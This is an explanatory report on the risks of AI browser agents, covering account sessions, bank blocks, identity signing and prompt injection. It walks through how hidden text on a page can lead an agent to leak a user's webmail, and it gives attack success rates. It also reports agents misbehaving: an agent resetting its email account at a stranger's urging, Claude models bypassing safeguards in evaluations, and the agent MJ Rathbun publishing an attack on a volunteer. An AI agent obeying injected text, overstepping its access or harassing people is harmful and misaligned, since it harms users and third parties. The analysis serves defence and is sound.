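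Victoria Song, a technology journalist at The Verge, tried several AI browsers and found that they took more work than they saved, according to *Techjournalistens dom*, an article in the Swedish business newspaper Realtid. She often had to rephrase a request several times, and agents that put goods in a shopping cart were slow and kept asking for confirmation. The browsers did save time when she used them to summarise long documents, explain technical texts or compare products, tasks that require only reading. Song is one reviewer, and the products have changed since. The repeated confirmations will be hard to remove, however, because they protect the user from unwanted purchases.

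Agents also cost money. Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computing on each OSWorld 2.0 task it attempted and completed about a fifth of them, so each completed task cost roughly $350. That is more than many people earn in the hour and a half or so that a typical task takes. GPT-5.5 cost just under $200 per completed task by the same calculation. Shorter errands cost far less. Someone has to pay for the computing even when a user on a fixed subscription doesn't see the bill.

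### What would people lose without live access?

Without web access, models can answer almost no questions about recent facts, scoring below 2% in *LiveBrowseComp*. But that experiment compares search with no search, so it doesn't show what people would lose if agents could search only stored copies of web pages. A copy made last week would contain most of the facts in the test, but its flight prices and restaurant availability would already be out of date. Stored copies might therefore provide much of the benefit of live access for answers and research, depending on how often the company updates them.

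An agent needs the live web to complete errands, because a stored page can't accept a booking. An agent with read-only access could still find the right form and draft the answers, leaving the user to submit it. That would be a minor inconvenience for many users, but it could remove most of the benefit for those who find websites hard to use.

Developers also lose out when agents can't use the live web. In October 2026, after finding that Claude models had misused real websites during testing, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. It dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. A company that drops an evaluation can no longer use it to compare its model with others, and an offline version may miss problems that only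 appear on real sites. Sydney Von Arx, who has worked on AI evaluations at the research organisation METR, said in a TechCrunch report of 9 October that models are hard to develop without the open internet.

Her remark is a judgement about developing models, and the benchmarks can't confirm it because they test finished ones. OSWorld 2.0 shows that developers can replace part of the live web if they build dozens of websites, fill them with believable records and keep checking that agents can't cheat. It doesn't show how well a model trained only on such copies would perform on real websites. Anthropic hasn't committed to finding out, since it plans to keep the restrictions only until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

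## What happens when an agent acts under someone's name, accounts or IP address?

Many tasks require an account, and the easiest way to give an agent one is to let it use the user's. The website then treats the agent's actions as the user's, and anyone who receives a message or an order from the account usually does too.

### Whose account is it, and who is driving?

Once someone has logged in, the website accepts the session cookie in their browser in place of the password and any code from their phone. Help Net Security's *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (2026) explains that criminals steal these cookies because a copy opens the account without either.

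An agent can get the same access with the user's consent. Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers from a program, can save a logged-in browser's cookies to a file and load them later. According to TinyFish's *the cookies long silence*, an agent that loads such a file can do everything the cookies permit, and the server receives the same headers it would receive from a person.

Some websites have started to tie each session to one device. Vercel, which hosts websites, announced this in November 2026. The browser keeps a secret key in the computer's secure hardware and must prove it holds the key each time it renews a short-lived cookie. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer soon loses access. But the method doesn't distinguish an agent from its user, because an agent in the user's browser can use the same key. It would be a bigger obstacle for an agent running on a company's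 remote computer with a copied session.

### Token's agent, Rehearsal

Token, a company that sells security for AI agents, tells its customers that an agent should have its own identity, access that fits its job, and a record of its actions separate from any person's. In *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (The Hacker News, 2026), Token describes building an agent that broke all three rules by default.

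The agent, Rehearsal, answers questions about Token's platform by carrying out the steps in the user's browser tab, where it opens pages, sets filters and fills in forms. When it clicks a button, the browser sends a request with the user's cookie attached. The server looks up the account, checks its permissions, carries out the request and can only record it under the user's name. The server is working correctly, but it checks only what the account may do and has no information about what the user asked the agent for. If something goes wrong, an administrator who reads the log will find an employee's name beside an action the employee may never have seen.

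Token gave Rehearsal less access than the user has. The agent can read dashboards but not change them, can't save anything without the user's approval, and leaves secret fields empty. It never sends a call that the platform has refused, and it reads the page's accessibility labels to find out what each button does. While Rehearsal works, the platform dims and locks the page and shows who has control. Token records every move in a session, including those it blocked.

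Token could do this because it wrote both the agent and the website. But when someone else's agent works in a company's customer database, the website doesn't detect the agent, and the agent has to work out for itself which button deletes a record.

Token, which has an interest in making this problem sound serious, overstates one part of it by calling the agent's clicks "inherently indistinguishable" from the user's. A website can't tell them apart by the cookie, but Wang and colleagues found that behaviour could distinguish them on their test site. A website may therefore be able to make a good guess about whether the user or the agent is acting. That may be enough to justify an extra check, but it is a poor basis for deciding who sent a disputed payment.

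### Messages, purchases and broken terms

An agent's mistakes in a person's mail account look like that person's mistakes. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and told one to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept replying to messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers took several days to refine the instruction. The replies came from the agent's own address, so recipients could blame the agent. If they had come from a person's work account, clients would have blamed that person, who might not have found out until somebody complained.

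Giving an agent its own name protects the operator's reputation, but the people the agent writes about may not know whom to hold responsible. This happened when an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer.

When an agent buys something through a user's account, the shop has a saved card, a saved address and a valid session, so it has no obvious reason to query the order. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* gives survey results in which only 35% of consumers would let an agent access their saved payment details. Meta, which launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, offers free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for loss, damage, price drops and other problems. Such cover can compensate the user for a bad purchase, but only if they notice the purchase was bad.

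A user can also break a website's rules through an agent, without visiting the site themselves. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports Amazon's warning that continued access by an unauthorised agent violates its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace in September, saying the agent appeared to capture and store customers' login details, and has sued Perplexity over the Comet browser. Delta and Yelp have also blocked agents.

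These companies have aimed their measures at agents. But when a website suspects that software is running an account and can't tell it from the owner, the simplest way to stop the software is to lock the account, which shuts out the owner too. An owner who uses that account for work or medical care would lose much more than the agent's errand was worth.

### Whose IP address does the website see?

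An agent running on someone's laptop uses that person's IP address. Many sites watch for addresses that send too many requests or try pages that visitors rarely open, and may slow the connection, show a CAPTCHA or block the address. These measures affect everyone who shares the connection, so an agent that checks ticket prices every few seconds could get a whole household or office banned from the site.

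Websites also keep logs of the addresses that contact them. A site can't name the subscriber from an address alone, but the internet provider can usually do so using the address and the time of the request, and the police or a court can often require it to. The subscriber is whoever pays for the connection, and may not be the person using the agent or even know that anyone in the building has one. If an agent looking for a shortcut tests a stranger's website for weaknesses, investigators may contact the subscriber first. If someone saved the records kept by the agent or its developer, those could later show what happened.

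A remote browser protects the user's home IP address from bans. But many customers of the same remote browser company share a range of addresses, and a site that has trouble with one agent may block the whole range. A remote browser also does little to keep the user anonymous once they log in, because the login cookie identifies the account.

All this follows from how websites and internet providers use IP addresses, and doesn't show how often agents get their users banned or traced.

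### Why did banks shut agents out?

Banks had more to lose than most websites, and several moved to block outside agents within weeks of Muse's launch. On 13 October 2026, Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said the bank was blocking them from logging in to customers' accounts or acting in them (Hong 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). He warned that there could be thousands of rogue agents. Citigroup and the brokerage Charles Schwab described similar blocks three days later, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

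In *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, an Axios article based mostly on unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported that major banks were finding outside agents in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a login and permission to use it, which most banks' rules forbid. In other cases, agents had contacted call centres or appeared to take actions that the customer hadn't asked for. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, though its spokesperson said it had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms.

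There is good evidence that banks restricted agents, but much less that agents disobeyed their users. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that Reuters separately reported the blocking, while the claims about agents exceeding their instructions came from Axios. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Mills's own sources also said that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. Those banks therefore can't easily know that an agent acted alone.

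The number of blocked attempts was also small. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his firm blocked "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week. In Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*, he says he thinks there are few because people don't use agents that way in their financial lives. The banks were mainly preparing for a problem they expected to grow.

Their security argument applies even if every agent works as intended. As National Law Review explains, an agent with a customer's password has all of the customer's permissions, with no separate limits or audit trail. Fraudsters could steal the password from the company that runs the agent, or pass off their own program as a customer's agent. If thousands of legitimate agents log in from unfamiliar computers, the signs banks use to spot stolen accounts also become less useful, even for customers who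 have never used an agent.

Banks also have a commercial reason to block outside agents. Current accounts in the US pay about 0.1% interest on average, and an agent could move spare money every night into something that pays between 3.3% and 5%. At those rates, $10,000 would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. One estimate put the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* reports that JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more interest.

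The two motives are hard to separate because both currently lead to the same policy. They will be easier to tell apart once outside agents can identify themselves and accept limits, which would give a bank less reason to refuse them on security grounds but wouldn't change its interest in protecting cheap deposits. JPMorgan says it is committed to secure connections for agents but has set no timeline for letting them act in accounts.

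Banks are rewriting their contracts. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk, treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and accepts no duty to monitor agents. Under Chase's new agreement, in force from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access has authorised everything it does. So although Chase blocks agents, its customers take the risk for any that get through. These contracts make it matter less to the bank whether the customer or an agent acted, but they don't help anyone find out.

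### Should customers be free to choose their own helper?

The argument for letting agents into bank accounts is that the money belongs to the customer. People have always had help with their finances from accountants, secretaries and adult children, and it seems odd that a bank can veto a helper because it is software. A banking source told Reuters that nobody can automatically call an agent's access unauthorised if the account holder voluntarily shared the login. The ban also does the most harm to customers who can't manage the bank's website themselves.

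US law gives customers partial support for this position. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share account data, free of charge, with customers and third parties they had authorised. A federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing it, and the bureau is now reconsidering who counts as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge. Even as first written, the rule required banks to share data with outside companies through a separate interface, partly so that those companies would stop logging in with customers' passwords. A customer could use the rule to argue for an agent that reads the account, but it would not give the agent the right to log in as the customer.

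JPMorgan, Citigroup and Schwab all accept read access in some form. A JPMorgan customer can let an agent see balances through Plaid, a company that connects financial apps to banks. Mills compares this with the access budgeting apps such as Quicken already have. Even read access can burden a bank. JPMorgan disputed the volume of requests with Plaid in 2025 and found that only 13% of them came from customers making transactions. Plaid eventually agreed to pay for access.

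The comparison with a human helper also partly supports the banks. A Chase spokesperson said that customers shouldn't give their usernames and passwords to anyone, which includes a daughter or an accountant. People who need lasting help can usually arrange formal authority, so the bank knows who the helper is. The customer's argument therefore strongly supports having a helper, but gives little support for using one that the bank mistakes for the customer.

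An agent with its own login, a spending limit and a list of approved payees would meet most of the reasonable demands on both sides. Banks do not offer this yet. Schwab is building connections that would let outside agents look up balances and do research, but not move money. Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, wants a human to remain involved when money leaves an account. An agent could still find the bill and prepare the payment, leaving the customer only to approve it.

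### How do agents affect other people's identities?

A person with bad intentions can also use an agent to help impersonate somebody else. This takes research, and agents are good at collecting scattered facts. In an experiment with models from 2024, researchers asked GPT and Claude to collect contact details for computer science professors at ten leading universities and students in their laboratories. Google's Gemini refused the same request.

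When the models could follow links, GPT found the names of 509 of 514 students and Claude found 463. The researchers then had GPT look for the contact details of 439 students, and it found email addresses for 318, personal web pages for 226, phone numbers for 69 and office addresses for 63. The models did clearly worse without web access. GPT produced only 36 correct phone numbers and 39 correct office addresses for the professors, and both models invented many names when asked for students' names.

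The researchers scored generously, counting a detail as found if any one of five attempts was right. Everything the models found was also already public, and academics publish more about themselves than most people do. A patient person could have compiled the same list. The agent mainly saves labour, which matters because researching each victim is part of what makes targeted fraud expensive. The same researchers described how an attacker could start with only an email address and have an agent look up its owner, choose a plausible sender and write the message.

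Newer products were not obviously more careful. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) describes tests of common browser agents on 20 kinds of abuse, including opening multiple accounts, testing payment cards and impersonating customer support. The agents attempted nearly every malicious request, though they did not necessarily succeed. hCaptcha also benefits from such a result because it sells tools for keeping bots out of websites. Still, the tests suggest that in October 2025 developers hadn't trained or instructed their agents to refuse much of this abuse.

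### Agents that obey strangers

People other than the owner can also use an agent that holds the owner's access. Shapira and colleagues tested this by inviting twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents. Each agent had an owner and its own email account, and was on Discord, a chat service where other people could also message it.

In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent she didn't own, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was. The researcher then told it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so as she kept pressing, it looked for other ways and eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, and did so again when Ash double-checked. Ash then reset the account and lost access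 to its mail, without properly verifying that the secret was gone.

Ash paused for approval before doing something drastic, as safety advice recommends, but it accepted approval from the person who wanted the damage done, and its owner had no say. A confirmation step protects an owner only if the software around the model checks who is confirming. A display name on a chat service is weak evidence of identity because people can choose it, and *Agents of Chaos* also reports cases of identity spoofing. In other cases, agents disclosed sensitive information or ran destructive commands.

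Shapira and colleagues tested whether such failures were possible, not how common they are. They gave the agents unrestricted control of their virtual machines and let strangers talk to them directly, against OpenClaw's security advice. Someone who follows that advice and keeps their agent's chat private should be much safer from this problem. Email is harder to close off, because an agent that handles an inbox is there to deal with messages from other people.

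### How could an agent identify itself?

An agent could put its name in the user-agent string, but any program can copy that text. A signature is harder to fake. The agent's developer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs parts of each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Web Bot Auth, the leading scheme of this kind, is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. OpenAI signed ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025.

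A bank needs to know which agent is calling, whom it works for and what that person has allowed it to do. As The Hacker News explains, a Web Bot Auth signature would identify the agent, but the draft doesn't cover delegation, the link between an agent and the person who sent it. The session cookie identifies the account, but neither the signature nor the cookie shows whether the user asked the agent to check a balance or make a transfer.

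Google and Microsoft are drafting WebMCP, which would let a website publish a list of actions for agents and mark each one as read-only or consequential, so that an agent wouldn't have to guess what a button does. The actions would still run in the user's session with the user's full rights. Chrome's browsing agent asks for approval before payments and mass emails, and marks the pages it visited in the user's history. Microsoft lets administrators choose which sites an agent may browse and make it pause before entering passwords or card numbers. Neither company describes a way for the browser to signal to a website that an agent is in control. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy that would notify a company when an agent is acting for a customer.

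Developers have a practical reason not to identify their agents. Websites can easily block an agent that identifies itself, and Amazon and the banks have shown that they will, so it is unsurprising that Staufer and colleagues found that most agent products don't disclose what they are. Developers would have more reason to sign requests if websites gave signed agents something that hidden ones couldn't get, such as the connections that Schwab is planning. Criminals won't sign honestly, so signatures are more useful for admitting known agents than for catching bad ones.

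Until such standards exist, organisations can do some of this themselves. Playtech's *Un agent AI creat pentru securitate a încălcat toate regulile de protecție* reports Token's advice that companies find out which employees use browser agents and what those agents can access, and ask software suppliers whether their logs distinguish agents from staff. For payments and deletions, Token recommends explicit approval or a further identity check, such as a passkey. Passkeys typically require a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, so if the website requires a passkey before sending money, the agent can fill in the form but needs its user to complete the payment.

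## Can a web page take control of an agent that reads it?

In prompt injection, an attacker leaves instructions in a web page, a review or an email for an agent to read. The attacker doesn't have to talk to the agent, as the researcher who persuaded Ash to reset its email account did. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers had found ways to steal data through prompt injection, including ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft Copilot and OpenAI's Operator. The companies fixed most of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which the stolen data left, but the models could still follow a stranger's instructions.

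### Why would an agent obey a page?

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the page the agent has just opened as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text it works with. Developers put markers between these parts and train models not to follow instructions that appear in a page. But the markers are also tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, so nothing in the model guarantees that it will ignore them.

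Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a website's form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats a customer's name as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. An agent can't ignore every instruction on a page either, because the user wants it to follow some of them, such as an instruction to enter a date of birth in a certain format.

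The user is usually the victim of prompt injection. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules.

### From hidden text to stolen mail

Suppose someone asks an agent in their logged-in browser to read the reviews of three hotels and recommend one. An attacker has posted a review that ends with a paragraph in white type on a white background. People can't see the paragraph, but an agent that reads the page's underlying text receives it with everything else. In it, the attacker tells the agent to fetch something from the user's email, as if this were another step in the task.

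The model outputs a call to open the user's webmail. The mail site accepts the user's cookie, and the messages on the screen become part of the model's input. The model then outputs a call to open an address on the attacker's website, with some of the user's mail added to the end of the address. This is an ordinary GET request, but the attacker's server logs the addresses that browsers request, so the attacker now has that mail. The agent then returns to the reviews and recommends a hotel, and the user may never find out what happened.

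Browsers normally stop one website from reading a user's data on another, under a rule called the same-origin policy. An agent that can open both sites can carry data between them. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with agents in early 2026. In four of them, a page containing injected instructions could make the agent read data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), a post on a software security blog.

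### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The attack on the hotel customer needed private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. An agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft, and removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model obeys the attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a rule for developers. It says that, until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

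- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's rule differs from Willison's trifecta mainly in C. The trifecta concerns stolen data, while Meta's rule also covers an attacker who makes the agent delete files or send a payment.

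Meta gives the example of an agent that manages an inbox. A spam email could make it collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by letting the agent read only mail from trusted senders, by keeping real private data away from it, or by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Each option makes the agent less useful.

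The five levels of access compare as follows:

| Level | Untrusted content | Private data | A way to send data out or change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stored copies | Yes | What the user types or connects | Very little, as no request reaches a website |
| 2. Live pages, read-only | Yes | What the user types or connects | Yes, through the addresses it opens |
| 3. Forms in a clean browser | Yes | What the user types or connects | Yes |
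| 4. Logged-in browser | Yes | Everything in the open accounts | Yes |
| 5. Standing agent | Yes | Usually accounts, often files | Yes, often with nobody watching |

Level 2 is riskier than "read-only" sounds. If the user has connected their files, the agent has the full trifecta, since it can leak data just by requesting a page. Among other protections, Meta suggests letting an agent open only addresses that come from trusted sources, and none that it has built itself. Even level 1 can leak data, because an answer can contain a link that sends data out when the user clicks it.

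An agent at level 3 satisfies the Rule of Two if the user gives it nothing sensitive. Meta describes a similar research assistant, which runs in an isolated browser without saved logins. A hijacked agent at this level can't steal much from its operator, but it could still post abuse or spam on a stranger's website, perhaps from the operator's IP address. Meta says satisfying the rule isn't enough to protect against spam or agents' own mistakes.

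At level 4, the agent has all three properties whenever it opens a page that a stranger can write on. The Rule of Two then requires supervision, but Meta warns that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. Supervision is even harder at level 5, where the agent works in the background and, as Meta acknowledges, waiting for a person may be impractical. An agent can sometimes avoid having all three properties at once by browsing first, then losing its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

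### How often do attacks work?

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* introduced a browser extension in August 2025 and reported one of the first published measurements of how often attacks on such a product succeed. In 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025) called the 11.2% figure "a catastrophic failure rate". Both rates are for an autonomous mode that let the extension act without asking the user, which Anthropic did not recommend.

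In November 2025 Anthropic published results from testing Claude Opus 4.5 against a program that adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without additional safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks the model encountered succeeded. Anthropic's older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, and its improved ones to 1.4%.

Anthropic used another test for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. In the model's system card, a safety report published with the model, Anthropic describes 129 browser environments with attacks by professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company selected environments in which the agent would always see the attack, and kept them out of training. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the attack had achieved its aim. These are the results for models that reasoned at length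 before acting:

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments broken at least once, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Auto mode is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. One part inspects incoming pages for injected instructions and another blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack must get past both. It made a large difference for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, where attacks succeeded almost a third of the time without it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the next Opus model, from September, as more resistant than Opus 5.

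Zero successes is a very good result, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the 129 environments were a random sample, the result would still be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of environments, using the standard 95% limit of roughly 3 divided by the sample size. But they were not a random sample, and the attacker could practise on the test itself. Real attackers usually can't do that, so the test may overstate the danger, but it also can't include techniques that nobody has invented yet.

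### Does the number of attempts matter?

The success rate of a single attempt can make an agent look safer than it is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which one very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The attacker's success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in 100 would almost always succeed. The 63% rate therefore suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was consistently vulnerable to others, which would let an attacker reuse one that worked.

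Similarly, in Anthropic's test of Opus 5 on programming tasks, only 0.56% of attacks succeeded, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 13. With the filter for incoming text switched on, that fell to four scenarios.

Few other developers publish comparable figures for browsers. In June 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and only Anthropic's reported a test of injection in the browser. OpenAI gave a single score for attacks through connected services. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the company tests Chrome's agent on thousands of imitation websites. The agent requests real addresses, and a program secretly sends it to the imitations, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. This makes the test more realistic, but the description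 of the method doesn't show how often attacks work.

Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes helped build a benchmark for comparing developers, with 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported these results in its own system card, and it is unclear whether the other companies' models had extra safeguards in the test. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that the choice of model matters a lot.

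A large number of test attacks doesn't guarantee broad coverage. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which researchers attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 and the other 4,282. The researchers then tried three new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. The most effective one hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the model trained on the smaller collection in 11. The researchers think this was partly because the tools kept rewording the same few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection gave worse protection in three of the study's four comparisons.

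### Pages that manipulate without giving orders

A website can also steer an agent through its design. Dark patterns are page designs that push visitors towards choices they didn't intend to make, such as an expensive delivery option that the site has already ticked. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested agents on 700 tasks containing these patterns. AI models generated 600 of the tasks, which people then checked, and the other 100 came from archived copies of real websites. An agent might have to buy a bouquet from a shop that quietly adds a vase to the order. The agent could always complete the task without falling for the trick.

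On the generated tasks, the dark patterns worked on GPT-5 70.8% of the time and on GPT-4o 78.5% of the time, compared with 31.0% for people. OpenAI's o3, running in a separate browsing program, was the least susceptible agent, at 59.6%. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed almost every task and never ended up with the unwanted result, so the dark patterns caused the unwanted results.

Cuvin and colleagues made some of the generated patterns harder after seeing an agent attempt them, which could have biased the test against agents. But designs from real websites gave similar results, working on agents 55.0% to 71.4% of the time and on people 33.4% of the time. Obstruction, such as making a subscription hard to cancel, worked on agents almost every time. People did little better than agents when a site sneaked extra items into an order, falling for it 54.5% of the time, compared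 with 62.5% for GPT-5.

Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. Warnings in the prompt and separate models that checked for manipulation helped inconsistently. The agents date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But a filter that looks for injected instructions is unlikely to block a page with a pre-ticked box, which the shop would use even if no agent ever visited.

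Messages from people the user knows can also lead an agent to depart from the user's instructions. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on tasks in nine simulated apps. In one task, the user asks the agent to set a particular password, and the agent then finds an email in which the user's friend says the password is too short and suggests another. Requests like this made the models fail, on average, 42.2% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. For the stronger models, such requests did more damage than instructions planted in a record. Training a model to spot suspicious text may therefore do little to teach it whose requests to follow.

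### What would a small risk add up to?

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 pages carries an attack, and 1 attack in 100 works. An agent that reads 50 pages a day reads 18,250 in a year. Each page has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hijacking it, so the chance of at least one hijacking in a year is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^18,250 ≈ 17%

Both rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If attacks succeed 3.70% of the time, as they did against Opus 5 without safeguards, the chance rises to about 49%. At the 0.08% measured for Opus 4.8 in auto mode, it falls to 1.4%. If only 1 page in 100,000 carries an attack and 1 attack in 100 works, the chance is about 0.2%. An agent that visits the same few well-run websites every day probably faces a lower risk than one that reads forums and incoming email.

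Many people use the same model, so an attack that works on one person's agent may work on thousands of others. Anthropic points out that an attacker can put a single attack on a public page and compromise every vulnerable agent that reads it, without choosing a victim. The calculation also misses this because it treats each page as an independent risk.

### Can developers solve the problem?

In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That month the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, because models don't separate instructions from data.

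Anthropic's test results give some reason for optimism. The published success rate of attacks on its best-protected browser agents fell from 11.2% in August 2025 to 1.4% in November and 0% the following July. The three tests used different attacks and numbers of attempts, so they don't form a single trend. But the later attackers could adapt or practise, so easier tests probably don't explain the whole improvement.

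These positions are compatible because they use different standards for a solution. Willison wants something like the fix for SQL injection, which works however the attacker words the text. He considers a product that stops 95% of attacks a failure, since attackers can keep rewording their instructions until one gets through. Developers who report falling rates show that attacks have become rarer and harder to carry out. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) accepts both points in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He thinks preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting better at blocking specific attacks.

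Recent research fits his view. The researchers who compared the two attack tools also trained small models to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. Standard attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who rewrote their instructions over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. In November 2026, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider in simulated office work. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so independent tests would be more convincing.

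Stricter filters can also make an agent less useful. In the same study, a detector called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the new training did, but it discarded every document it flagged, including some with information the agent needed. Under one kind of attack, the agent completed only about 16% of its users' tasks.

How much the remaining risk matters depends on what a hijacked agent could do. An attack success rate of 0.08% might be acceptable if the agent can only give a bad hotel recommendation, but it is much harder to accept if the agent can empty a bank account. In that case, the Rule of Two protects better than another small improvement in the model, because it limits the damage even when an attack works.

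## What embarrassing or unlawful things have agents done on ordinary tasks?

Even when no attacker is involved, agents also take unsanctioned actions, which their operators neither asked for nor allowed. On ordinary jobs such as fixing software, practising with forms and collecting statistics, they have published an attack on a volunteer, sent police an invented tip about a murder and filed unwanted visa applications. Most of the known cases come from tests at the companies that build the models, because those companies keep detailed records and have started searching them. However, the case that most hurt a particular person happened in public.

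### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In early 2026 he turned down a code change from MJ Rathbun, an AI agent with its own account on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Shambaugh considers the post an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent submitted the code, attacked Shambaugh and then published an apology within 59 hours of continuous activity.

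Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published the statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set up MJ Rathbun with OpenClaw as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. It was supposed to find and fix bugs, then submit the fixes. It also scheduled its own work, answered comments and wrote a blog so the operator could follow its progress without receiving messages. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and afterwards told the agent only to act more professionally.

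OpenClaw agents have a "soul" document, a plain text file that describes their personality and is read at the start of each session. MJ Rathbun's described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to champion free speech and not to stand down when it was right. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak. It did include an invitation for the agent to edit the file. The operator doesn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions.

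Nobody has proved that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh, the victim, puts the probability at 75%. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. He thinks the posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and their style is very different from the operator's. But the operator is anonymous, may have made up the statement, and could have sent the agent instructions at any time. Only the agent's activity on GitHub is public. One of Shambaugh's readers suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent, because the attack seemed too unlike its other posts. The probabilities are Shambaugh's personal judgement, though he sets out the evidence against his view in detail.

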